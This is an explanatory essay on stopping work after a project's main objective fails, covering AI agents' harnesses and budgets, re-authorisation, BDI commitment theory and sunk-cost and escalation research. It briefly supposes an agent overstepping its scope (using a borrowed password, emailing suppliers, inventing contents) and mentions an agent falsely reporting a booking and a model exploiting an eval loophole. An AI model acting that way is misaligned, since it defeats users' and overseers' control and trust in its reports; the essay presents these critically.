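# After the main objective fails: why projects and AI agents keep going, and how to set the conditions for stopping

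## When a project's main objective has failed

People approve a project to get a particular result. If that result proves out of reach, the project usually still has money, staff, permissions and a list of planned steps, and someone has to decide what to do with them. The same thing happens on a small scale with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line.

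In an invented case, a user asks an agent to summarise a file called supplier-review.pdf, which she needs for a meeting at two o'clock. The agent looks in the shared folder and then the archive folder, but finds no such file. The file does not exist because the colleague who promised to write the review never did. The search has used four minutes of the agent's three-hour budget, and the agent still has a working browser and an email tool that can reach anyone in the company.

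The *primary objective* is the result that someone approved the work to get, and without which they would not have approved it. In this example, it is a summary of that file. A summary of another document about suppliers is a different result, however good it is. The user might have provided an email tool and three hours for that summary too, but nobody has asked her.

*Remaining actions* are the steps a project could still take after its main objective has failed. The agent could search the web for opinions of the same suppliers, or write to the suppliers. It could also guess the review's contents from the file's name and summarise the guess. Some of these steps are harmless, and one might even please the user, but she didn't ask for any of them for its own sake.

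A few remaining actions, called *closing actions*, are needed only to stop safely, such as securing equipment, undoing changes, preserving records and reporting. The agent has few of these. It should delete any temporary copies, keep the list of folders it searched and tell the user that it found no file. A drug trial with enrolled patients has many more. The tool used does not determine whether something is a closing action. For example, emailing the user helps close the task, but emailing the suppliers would start something new.

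A *termination condition* is a test, set in advance, for when to end work under the original plan. "If the file is in neither the shared folder nor the archive, stop and tell me" would have been enough.

*Re-authorisation* is a fresh decision, by someone entitled to make it, on whether a remaining action may go ahead as a project of its own. If the user replies, "Then find the suppliers' published accounts and summarise those", she has approved a new task with its own purpose and, if she chooses, its own budget. The agent may propose this but cannot approve it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar rule. An agent that cannot complete a task within the agreed scope should notify the user and seek approval, and it must stay within that scope even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. The models may not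 always follow this rule.

### Three kinds of failure

In the original case, the objective is impossible because there is no review to summarise. If the review existed as a bad scan and the agent got half the figures wrong, the objective would have been attempted but not achieved. If the file were legible but the suppliers then went bankrupt and the company cancelled the meeting, the agent could still produce the summary, but the change in circumstances would have made it useless.

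An *impossible task* is one that nobody can complete by the permitted means, whether or not anyone knew this when they set it. If the review had been in a colleague's private folder, the agent might have reached it with a borrowed password, but the task would still count as impossible because the user's permission did not cover that. Someone with the authority to widen the permission could make the task possible.

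Computer scientists worked on these distinctions long before language models existed. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque set out to make explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) then used a short version of the definition of commitment in *On Acting Together*. An agent is committed to a goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and goes on wanting this until it comes to believe one of three things: that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds. In the file example, *p* is "the user has her summary" and *q* is "she needs it for the meeting". The three beliefs are then, in order, that the work is finished, that it is impossible, and that it has lost its point.

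A missed attempt is not on that list, so by this definition an agent that misses is still committed and should try again. Trying again makes sense when a door is jammed, but much less sense when a rocket has blown up with its only payload. So a miss counts as failure of the primary objective only where the approval covered a limited number of attempts, or where another attempt would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. The second case calls for a *futility rule*, a termination condition that stops work when success has become too unlikely to justify the resources still needed.

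A failed attempt also changes the world, and the agent may have to revise its plans as a result. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) distinguished an action that fails from one that never happens. They gave the example of a thief who bungles a bank robbery, which brings about a different situation from staying at home. Closing actions therefore tend to require more work after a failed attempt than after an early discovery that the task was impossible.

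A project can be late or over budget without its main objective having failed. If the file exists but takes an hour to download, the user still wants the summary and can still have it. If the file is nine hundred pages long and reading it will use twice the budget, she has to decide whether the summary is worth the extra. Delay and overspending become failure when they make the objective unreachable or pointless, as when a summary for a two o'clock meeting arrives at three. Until then, the project can still serve the purpose for which it was approved.

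A finished task can look like a failed one because both can leave budget and permissions unused. Neither the agent that delivers a good summary after twenty minutes nor the agent that found no file is entitled to use the remaining time on something else, though the first has a result to hand over.

### Why someone has to declare it

Every condition for stopping in that 1990 definition depends on what the agent believes. In this case, supplier-review.pdf does not exist, but the agent has found only that it was not in two folders. If the agent never concludes that the file is missing, it will keep looking until the time runs out, which is consistent with the definition.

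The evidence is often too noisy to settle whether the main objective has failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that an agent's results vary from run to run, so it may succeed at one task 90% of the time and at another 50%. At 50%, three misses in a row will happen by chance one time in eight, so a short run of misses does little to separate a hard task from an impossible one. A long run is more informative. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many trials (the guide's example is a hundred), the usual explanation is a broken task, not an incapable agent. In one case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for testing agents, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic check looks in one particular place. The result looks like a missed attempt, even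 though the agent could pass only by guessing the location. Anthropic's advice is a rule of thumb, not a measured rate, and few people outside a test laboratory repeat a request often enough to apply it.

Failure is harder to judge when a task has several objectives. If the user had also asked for a list of the suppliers' telephone numbers, that part would still be possible. By the definition, the task has failed if she would not have approved the work for the telephone numbers alone, but she may never have considered that. A large public project with a dozen stated benefits can continue for years because one of them has not yet failed.

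Often nobody has agreed on how to test whether the objective has been met, either. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats unambiguous, measurable objectives as a requirement for reliability, and Anthropic asks that two experts working separately reach the same verdict on whether an agent has passed. An instruction like "Summarise this" does not meet that standard. The agent's own account cannot replace a test, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking. Written tests can also be flawed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking exercise as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Even a flawed test, though, gives people something definite to discuss and correct.

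When several parties share a goal, a member who discovers that it is impossible needs to tell the others. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers, one leading the other home. If the leader realises that he does not know the way, he has every reason to give up leading, and if the two have only separate intentions, nothing stops him from speeding off without explanation. The follower, in turn, may mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that the leader has given up, and make other plans. Levesque and colleagues propose a joint commitment, under which a member who discovers that the goal is impossible stops pursuing it but takes on the new goal of making that known, and keeps this new goal until everyone believes that the original is impossible and knows that the others believe it too.

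Their proof assumes that a member who has concluded that the goal is impossible never changes his mind, and that the message can always get through. Neither assumption holds in real teams. Engineers disagree about whether a design can work, and some change their minds. A footnote in the same paper suggests avoiding this problem by building an expiry date into the reason for the commitment. The team can then dissolve the commitment on that date without agreeing on whether the goal was ever possible.

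Someone has to declare the failure or decide in advance what event will count as declaring it. Until the failure is declared, everyone else on the project can reasonably assume the plan still stands and will keep ordering parts. The party that discovers the failure may not be the one that should declare it. The agent is well placed to find out that the file doesn't exist, but the user set the objective, so giving it up is the user's decision.

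### Agents, harnesses, budgets and reward

A language model on its own cannot keep working on a task, because it takes in text, puts out text and stops. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, gives the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and controls whether it runs for another step. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Others use it for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for questions about stopping, since the instructions, the tools and the loop all affect when an agent stops.

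In the invented case, the harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to list the contents of the shared folder. The harness carries this out, adds the listing to the text and calls the model again. Each such round is a step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit. An agent can therefore keep running because the model keeps producing tool requests or because the harness is set up to start it again. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic mentions developers who use scripts to keep an agent going.

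Those limits are the *budget*. A step budget caps the number of rounds. A token budget caps the amount of text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Providers commonly charge by the token. A budget can also be a sum of money or a stretch of time. Three hours is realistic, since the same Anthropic post describes coding sessions that ran for several hours without a person involved. The *Model Spec* suggests recording such limits in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. It also requires a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

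A budget will eventually stop an agent, but it stops a hopeless task at the same point as a promising one. With only a three-hour limit, the agent with no file to summarise may stop after four minutes or after three hours, and the limit doesn't make the earlier stop more likely.

*Reward* is the score an agent receives at an earlier stage, while a developer is training the model. The agent attempts many practice tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each run, either once at the end, for instance when a piece of code passes its tests, or at every step. The training software uses the scores to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. An agent working for a user normally receives no reward, but it keeps the habits that reward produced. If the practice tasks were all solvable and the score depended only on passing,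 then training never rewarded the model for correctly reporting that a task could not be done.

### Why work continues, and what should end it

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a review of research on human decisions by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that persistence after failure is not always a mistake. Psychologists often attribute people's persistence with chosen goals to *sunk cost*, meaning money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. But persistence may also save mental effort, protect a decision from distraction and keep people motivated while rewards are still far off. Designers of software agents have wanted some persistence for a similar reason, since a program that rethinks its plan at every disturbance gets little done. Persistence can become a problem when it continues after the objective has failed. It can turn into *escalation of commitment*, which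 means putting further resources into a course of action after clear signs that it is failing, or *mission drift*, in which an objective that nobody with authority has approved gradually replaces the approved one. Why does work continue once its main objective has failed, and how much of the explanation for people and organisations also applies to AI agents?

The other question is what should end it. In an older family of designs, known as belief-desire-intention or BDI, the agent held an intention until a stated condition was met, then reconsidered it. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with dozens of current systems. It reports no current system in its sample that combined lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them and control over the method in use. The sample was a selection, so someone may well have built one.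 But storing a task in an agent's memory falls far short of specifying the event that should make the agent give the task up, and nobody had specified that event in the case of the missing file.

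## Whether money already spent should count

For about a century, economists have rejected the common argument that a failing project should continue because stopping would waste the money already spent on it. *Nozick on Sunk Costs* (Steele, 1996) traces this rejection to the theory of opportunity cost, in which the cost of a choice is whatever the chooser gives up by making it. Money already spent is gone whether the project continues or stops, so it isn't part of the cost of either choice.

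The argument against counting past spending is that a choice can change only future costs and results. Past spending is the same under every option, so it cannot favour one over another. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985) state that sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* gives the example of a person who has bought two frozen dinners and will eat one and throw the other away. Eating the more expensive one feels less wasteful, but she has paid for both whichever one she eats.

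### A project that has spent 8 million

Suppose a project has spent 8 million of its 10 million budget. Success would be worth 20 million, but the chance of success has fallen to 5%. Finishing would cost the other 2 million, so on average it is worth

0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1 million.

Stopping is worth zero if closing down costs nothing and there is nothing to sell. So the project should stop, at least if its owners care about the average result rather than the thrill of a long shot.

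Counting the 8 million already spent doesn't change the comparison. Finishing then has an expected value of 0.05 × 20 − 10 = −9 million and stopping has a value of −8 million, so finishing is still worse by 1 million. The difference would be the same if the project had already spent 80 million or nothing at all.

Suppose the team proposes spending another 1 million to use its staff and equipment to try for a different result. It has a 50% chance of producing something worth 3 million, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 million. A team that hadn't already spent 8 million would expect the same gain from the same cost and odds, even though this team may describe it as getting some of the 8 million back.

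If the action also carries a 1% chance of doing 100 million of harm to other people, the sum changes sign:

0.5 × 3 − 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5 million.

The action would break even at a 0.5% chance of harm, so the decision depends on a small probability that nobody is likely to know well. The harm also falls outside the project, so a team that counts only its own costs and gains will still get +0.5 million. This is a good reason for someone other than the team to check the calculation.

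Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, says that someone honours a sunk cost if she picks one option over another but, with everything else the same, would have picked the other had she not already paid. For example, suppose a person has a $100 opera ticket but would rather stay at home. She is honouring a sunk cost if she goes because she bought the ticket, but would have stayed at home if she had found it. For the project, the test is whether anyone who received it free, in its present state, would pay 2 million for a 5% chance of 20 million.

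The same test can favour carrying on. If the chance of success were 15%, finishing would have an expected gain of 1 million, even though the whole project would have cost 10 million for an expected return of 3 million. A manager who stopped because 3 million is less than 10 million would be making a sunk-cost error in the opposite direction. In Doody's example, an owner buys a house to renovate and resell, just before prices fall. She sells it unrenovated because the total cost would now exceed the resale price, although finishing the work might have lost her less.

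### Reasons that depend on a chance of success

Most objections to the standard argument dispute what should be counted, not the arithmetic. One objection is that past spending carries information. *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020), a summary of work by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a doctor. Her investment and progress so far help predict whether she will get through medical school and a residency. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further by treating what people paid for something as evidence of what they thought it was worth. They may have thought about it for longer, or with better evidence, than whoever is deciding now. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) uses a similar idea in a theory that traces sunk-cost bias to limited memory. A manager who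 has forgotten why a project looked promising can partly infer the reason from how much she spent on it.

All of this is true, and the 5% estimate should account for it. Evidence about a project's prospects should change the estimated chance or value of success. Once it has, adding more for the 8 million would count the same evidence twice. Baliga and Ely themselves hold that a rational agent without such limits should ignore sunk costs.

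The evidence can also favour stopping. In Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 14*, an economist on a fishing trip wants to go home after catching only a piece of seaweed in an hour and a half, but his companion wants to give it a chance. The poor catch is evidence about their chances of catching fish, and it supports going home.

If the primary objective has definitely failed, its chance of success is zero, however confident people were earlier. The 8 million already spent is also weak evidence of the remaining action's value, because the people who approved that spending were judging the worth of something else.

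A second objection is that a nearly finished project is cheaper to finish. At the start, the example project would cost 10 million for a prize of 20 million, so it needed a chance of success above 50%. With 2 million left to pay, it needs a chance above only 10%. People who say "we've come this far" may have noticed this, and they can be right to continue at odds that would have ruled the project out at the beginning. But only the remaining cost matters. If the first 8 million had gone on foundations that turned out to be useless, leaving 10 million to pay, the project would again need a chance above 50%.

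Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before protesters found out. He said that by the time anyone challenged the licence, there would be a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground and nobody in their right mind would stop the project. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but he could still be right if the plant needed little more money to finish. That ought to worry whoever approves such projects, because a team can make stopping look foolish by spending quickly.

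When the objective is out of reach, spending the last 2 million achieves nothing, so finishing is worth −2 million. Past spending may still make a remaining action cheaper, for example if the team already has a laboratory. But using the laboratory is free only if nobody else wants it. If the owners could sell it for 3 million and the new work would wear it out, the cost of the remaining action rises from 1 million to 4 million and its value falls from +0.5 million to −2.5 million, before counting any possible harm.

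Continuing can also keep options open, and here the simple sum really can mislead. Suppose the project could run a test for 0.2 million that would reveal for certain whether it was going to succeed. It would then spend the remaining 2 million only after good news. The test is worth

0.05 × (20 − 2) − 0.2 = +0.7 million.

Committing now to finish the project loses 1 million on average, but paying for one more step is better than stopping today because the team can still stop if the result is bad. That advantage disappears if the team would carry on anyway.

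Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a survey of theories about why information systems projects keep going, describe several such options, including paying in stages and switching a system to a new use. They also describe a firm that must choose one of several technologies and can try only one at a time. The firm may do best to start with the risky technology that promises most, because starting with the safe one could leave the better one untried. Early bad news is to be expected under this plan, and an outsider could easily mistake it for escalation of commitment. Desai and Chulkov also report that as many as 40% of information systems projects show some escalation, and argue that it is hard to believe so many involve irrational errors. This argument is weaker, because many kinds of mistakes are common.

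Once failure is certain, running the test provides no new information and loses 0.2 million. The option to switch to a new use is still open, but it counts as a remaining action and still needs re-authorisation.

Michael Bowen, a management researcher, raised a different kind of objection in 1987, arguing that many supposed cases of escalation were real dilemmas when people decided them. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues restate his point that information can show a project has failed only by comparison with a credible criterion set beforehand. Without one, critics who call the decision an error are relying on a judgment nobody could have made at the time. They also complain that researchers had never explained how a project could be both "failing" and uncertain.

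Its main case is Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that other researchers had treated as a prime example of escalation. The projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and the estimated operating loss was more than $300 million. The provincial premier, William Bennett, told Radzicki and colleagues that the planners had wanted international attention, tourism, trade with Pacific countries and lasting improvements to the site. An operating loss does not show that any of these aims failed. Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer model in which a manager keeps revising an early estimate as costs and benefits come in. In the model, what looks like escalation can occur even when the manager makes no error.

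This shows that such a story is possible, but not that Expo was one. Bennett gave his account of the aims after the fair, and it would have been hard to fail at broad aims with no target. The general idea has some experimental support. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people allocate money to marketing a software product. When the results turned bad, people whose earlier feedback had been ambiguous increased their spending, while those whose feedback had been clear did not.

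Bowen's argument is a good reason to be slow to blame people for decisions they made when the evidence was unclear, but it doesn't justify counting the 8 million already spent when making those decisions. It no longer applies once a project has missed a criterion that everyone accepted in advance, because the failure is then not a matter of interpretation.

### Reasons that outlast the failure

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to sunk costs can be rational for three reasons: the information they carry, their effect on reputation, and limits on money and time. Those limits still apply after a project fails. An organisation that has spent 8 million of its 10 million cannot start a rival project that costs 10 million, so it has to compare finishing with whatever else 2 million will buy. But the constraint is the money it has left, not the money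 it has spent. If the objective is impossible, having only 2 million left is a reason to spend it more carefully.

Reputation is harder to dismiss, because a contractor known for finishing what it starts may win more work, and quitting could damage that. In a comment on Brian Weatherson's *Sunk Costs* (2004), John Quiggin points out that such a cost isn't sunk, because it is an investment in how others will treat the firm later, so it counts as a future benefit. In the example, the reputation gained by finishing would have to be worth more than 1 million to change the answer. Weatherson is unimpressed by the strategy in general. He compares it to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which works well until circumstances change.

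Managers may also continue a failing project to protect their reputations. Desai and Chulkov note that the manager in charge is often the first to learn that a project is failing. If she stops a project she chose, she reveals her own mistake, and her future pay may suffer. Continuing can then be rational for her but bad for the firm. A definite failure does not remove this motive and may well strengthen it while she is the only one who knows.

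Doody's defence of honouring sunk costs rests entirely on the wish to hide that things have gone badly. The person with the opera ticket can go and let everyone assume that she wanted to. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat and then has a dry weekend feels no urge to wear it, because everyone can see that it wasn't needed and wearing it would only draw attention to the wasted money. Doody therefore predicts that the pull to continue should weaken once a loss is common knowledge. He cites a few studies in which the sunk-cost effect shrank when it was clear to everyone that investing more would be worse than never having invested, though he calls the evidence scant. If he is right, declaring a failure openly removes much of the reputational reason for carrying on, because it is hard to become known for perseverance by working towards something that everyone knows is impossible.

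The same idea applies to private commitments. According to Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), the philosopher Robert Nozick saw following through as a kind of self-discipline that keeps people from starting too many foolish things. Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who buys a concert ticket on Friday because she knows that having paid will get her out of the house on Saturday. Weatherson distinguishes choosing a plan and sticking to it, which many philosophers defend, from letting past costs decide at a later stage, which few defend. Sticking to a plan may be wise even when someone no longer feels like it. But when the objective has become impossible, none of the plan's remaining steps can achieve it, and a plan can also include an instruction to stop.

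The last and most fundamental objection disputes the first premise. Perhaps a choice today can change the past, in the sense of changing what past events amounted to. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even a perfect chronicler could not have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on what came later.

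Kelly (2004), in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, argues that past effort can be a reason to finish a project. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he considers a valuable project whose original workers can no longer complete it. Someone else who finishes it "redeems" their efforts by preventing them from having been in vain. A person may reasonably want to redeem somebody's sacrifice, and can rationally choose to do so over an option with slightly better results.

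Kelly also challenges the reply that this isn't what economists meant. If honouring sunk costs means any increased tendency to continue after an investment, it includes redemption and so is not always irrational. If the definition excludes people who simply want to see projects finished, it also excludes some standard examples, such as the argument that the United States should stay in Vietnam so that its soldiers would not have died for nothing.

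The obvious reply is to ask how much redemption is worth and which efforts deserve it. Weatherson gives the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Signing a player is hardly the kind of sacrifice that calls for redemption. This is consistent with Kelly's argument. As *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* explains, someone who would sacrifice many more lives to redeem those already lost may be badly wrong, but her mistake is in what she values.

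Kauppinen instead counts a past investment as a sunk cost if and only if nothing the person can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for her. A concert ticket meets that test, so he agrees with the economists that she should go to the better concert. Years of work towards a worthwhile aim may not be a sunk cost.

Kelly's wish, in the words Doody quotes, is for past sacrifices to help bring about the thing for which people made them. If that thing is impossible, no further spending can satisfy the wish, so Kelly's version of the redemption argument gives no reason to continue.

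Kauppinen's version doesn't. He sides with the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who observed that people adopt new goals that give significance to what they have already done. Kauppinen's example is Jerry, a lawyer and recovering addict with two job offers, one helping young people with drug problems and the other helping immigrants. The first job would turn his lost years into useful experience, even though that wasn't why he drank. A team with a failed project can reason in the same way. If the laboratory produces something else, the 8 million will at least have contributed to it.

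This is the only objection that both still applies after a definite failure and directly supports a remaining action, so it deserves some weight, but probably not much. Jerry's two jobs are equally good in every other respect, so his past only has to break a tie. Kauppinen is also writing about what is good for a person from her own point of view as an agent, which does not settle what a team may do with a funder's money. In the worked example, the remaining action is worth −0.5 million because of a risk to outsiders, who have no stake in whether the team's earlier work meant something.

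Later choices can spoil the past as well as redeem it. Kauppinen imagines a scientist, Kathy, who has spent nine years on a successful campaign against a company's cattle feed and then gets a generous offer from that company. If she accepts, her achievement will soon be undone. Similarly, a team that ends an honest failure by causing 100 million of harm would spoil the value of the first 8 million it spent.

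## Why people and organisations carry on

Economists hold that past spending should not affect the decision to continue a project, but many people let it, and expect others to do the same. In November 1981, when Congress was due to review funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, allow that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but past spending was the reason he gave in public.

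*The psychology of project termination*, a Project Management Institute paper, lists the three most studied explanations for escalation of commitment: sunk cost, the wish to justify an earlier decision, and nearness to completion. Schultze (2012) also emphasises how people weigh losses. These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. A project that has spent a lot of money is usually also nearly finished, and if it is going badly, it is probably losing money under a manager who once argued for it.

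### Money spent, or work nearly finished

In the best-known experiment on sunk cost, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent 10 million dollars developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling an undetectable plane that was much faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would still spend the last of the research money on finishing their own plane. A second group read about the same rival, but their company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using its last 1 million dollars of research funds to develop one. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

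The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, a million dollars buys a finished plane, but in the second the students may have suspected that it would buy a poor one. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran another version in which the new plane would cost 10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This addresses the suspicion about quality but introduces a difference in cost. A company that ignored its past spending could still choose to finish one plane for 1 million and refuse to start another for 10 million.

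Their theatre experiment used real money and is cleaner. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people in the queue at a university theatre, randomly assigning each person to pay the normal $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. They then excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with the $2 and $7 discounts used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. The early difference is modest evidence, because it passed the usual statistical threshold only on a test for an effect in the predicted direction.

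A third experiment may not show a sunk-cost effect. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Just over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students that they had won a free trip and could take either one, about the same share (44 of 86) chose the $100 trip, even though they had paid nothing. Perhaps the students assumed that a more expensive trip would be better, despite what they had been told about enjoyment.

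Theatre tickets and ski trips also differ from projects because the buyer has nothing more to pay. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, separate decisions about using something already bought from decisions about putting more money into something unfinished. In their pooled analysis, a past payment influences use less as time passes, which fits the theatre result. In project decisions, past investment had a stronger influence when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next. They suggest that the elapsed time may also count as an investment.

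In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) noticed that the company in the story about the plane had both spent most of its budget and done most of the work. The students may therefore have wanted to finish the plane without caring much about the money. Conlon and Garland ran two experiments to separate the effect of money spent from that of work completed.

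In the first experiment, 582 business students took charge of a company developing a sonar-scrambling material for submarines on a budget of 10 million dollars. Conlon and Garland told some students that the company had spent 1, 5 or 9 million, and gave others no figure. They independently varied whether students were told that the work was 10%, 50% or 90% complete, or told nothing about completion. The students then gave the probability that they would authorise the next million. It rose from 60% to 64% to 72% as completion increased. As the amount spent increased, it went from 62% up to 68% and then down to 65%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

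A student whose company had spent 9 million of its 10 million had only 1 million left, which might have affected the answer. So in the second experiment, with 226 students, those who knew the budget always had 9 million left, whether the company had spent 1 million out of 10 or 9 million out of 18. All of them learned that a competitor was selling a better product. Their average probability of authorising another million was:

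| Money already spent | Work 10% complete | Work 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 59% |
| 9 million | 39% | 58% |

Spending nine times as much made almost no difference, while being nearly finished added about 19 percentage points.

Some of this could be sensible because, as Northcraft (1986) also notes, a nearly complete project is often cheap to finish. But the students do not seem to have worked out what finishing would cost. They were about equally willing to carry on with a project that had spent 1 million on its first 10% and one that had spent 9 million, though at those rates the first would need another 9 million and the second another 81 million.

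Conlon and Garland speculate that completing the project may replace making money as the goal, and that people want to complete it more strongly as they get closer. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), Garland and Conlon repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They again found strong evidence for the effect of completion and no sign of the typical sunk-cost effect. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of participants, but both papers come from the same two researchers and measure what people say they would do.

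### Justifying the first decision

People sometimes respond to bad news by investing more, and nearness to completion does not explain this. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested whether personal responsibility for the original choice does. In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students had to invest a company's money. In the central condition, a student chose one of two divisions to fund, learned that it had done badly, and then had more money to allocate. Staw varied whether the student was responsible for the first choice and whether it had turned out well or badly.

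Students responsible for a bad choice then put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded put into theirs. Past spending alone cannot explain the difference, because the successful choice had cost money too. The usual explanation is self-justification. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting that the first decision was a mistake, while investing more lets the person keep acting as if it had been sensible.

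If this is right, people should be more willing to abandon a project that someone else started. Arkes and Blumer tested this by changing the company in the story of the undetectable plane from the reader's own to "Acme Airlines". The share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64% (37 of 58). Personal involvement therefore seems to matter, but nearly two-thirds still wanted to finish a project that had nothing to do with them, while only 2 of 37 would have started it.

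Other experiments found less evidence that responsibility leads people to escalate. In their second experiment, Conlon and Garland told half the students that they had made the initial investment and the other half that they were newly hired consultants, with no detectable effect. They suspect that neither group felt much need to justify a decision about imaginary money. That is plausible, but it would also make the experiment a weak test. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reused the condition in which Staw's students were responsible for a failure, and observed no escalation. Some of their participants cut the funds for the division they had chosen, and others split the money about equally between the two.

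*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a review of the whole field, concludes that the wish to save face and protect a reputation strongly drives escalation. Questionnaires about imaginary investments may be a poor way to study this motive, because a student who fills one in during a lecture has very little reputation at stake.

### Losses and long shots

The fourth explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has already lost a lot therefore feels little extra pain from losing a bit more, while a win that would cancel the loss looks very attractive.

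The project from the previous section, which has spent 8 million and needs 2 million more to try for a prize of 20 million, can show how this works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gain of *x* million feels like √*x* and a loss of *x* million feels like −2√*x*. A manager who counts from the start of the project then faces three possible outcomes:

- stopping, a loss of 8 million, feels like −2√8 = −5.66
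- finishing and failing, a loss of 10 million, feels like −2√10 = −6.32
- finishing and succeeding, a gain of 10 million, feels like √10 = 3.16

She will continue if the chance of success *p* satisfies

3.16*p* − 6.32(1 − *p*) > −5.66,

which means any chance above about 7%. On the money alone, the chance would have to exceed 10%. A newcomer who received the project free would count from zero, and with the same feelings about gains and losses would want a chance of at least 40% before risking 2 million. So at 8% the manager goes ahead and loses 0.4 million on average, while the newcomer would not consider it.

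Arkes and Blumer add that people dislike a sure loss even more than its size would suggest. Stopping makes the loss certain, while carrying on leaves a chance of avoiding it. They cite a 1956 study of racetrack betting, which found that long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

The betting result fits the theory well, but Conlon and Garland's results do not. On the curve above, a loss that grows from 9 million to 10 million hurts much less than one that grows from 1 million to 2 million. Students who had spent 9 million should therefore have been much more willing to authorise the next million than students who had spent 1 million, but they were not. They may have measured losses from the present rather than from the start of the project. The theory is hard to test because it does not predict which starting point a person will use.

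### How strong the effect is

Roth and colleagues pooled about 100 results from research between 1976 and 2013. Past spending raised people's willingness to continue a project by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person with money already in the project is more willing to continue than about two-thirds of people without. For decisions about using something already bought, the average effect was 0.58, which was not reliably different from 0.44.

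Results varied widely around these averages. Even after Roth and colleagues allowed for age, time delay, type of study and several other features, the results for projects still had a standard deviation of about 0.8, nearly twice the average effect. The influence of past spending may therefore range from large to almost none, depending on the setting. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and many used students, so Roth and colleagues warn that they may overstate the effect among experienced professionals.

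According to Jackson (2018), Sleesman and colleagues reviewed over 160 studies and found strong evidence that earlier spending of money and time is associated with more escalation. One of those colleagues, Conlon, had previously found no such effect when he held the project's degree of completion constant. Both findings can be correct. If spending and completion rise together in most experiments, the average across those experiments will show a strong link between spending and escalation, whether spending or completion is responsible.

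Roth and colleagues offer a partial check on this. If other influences such as completion had produced most of the apparent sunk-cost effect, studies that failed to control for them should have found a larger effect. Those studies found a somewhat smaller one, although the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. It is too early to conclude that the sunk-cost effect is only an effect of completion.

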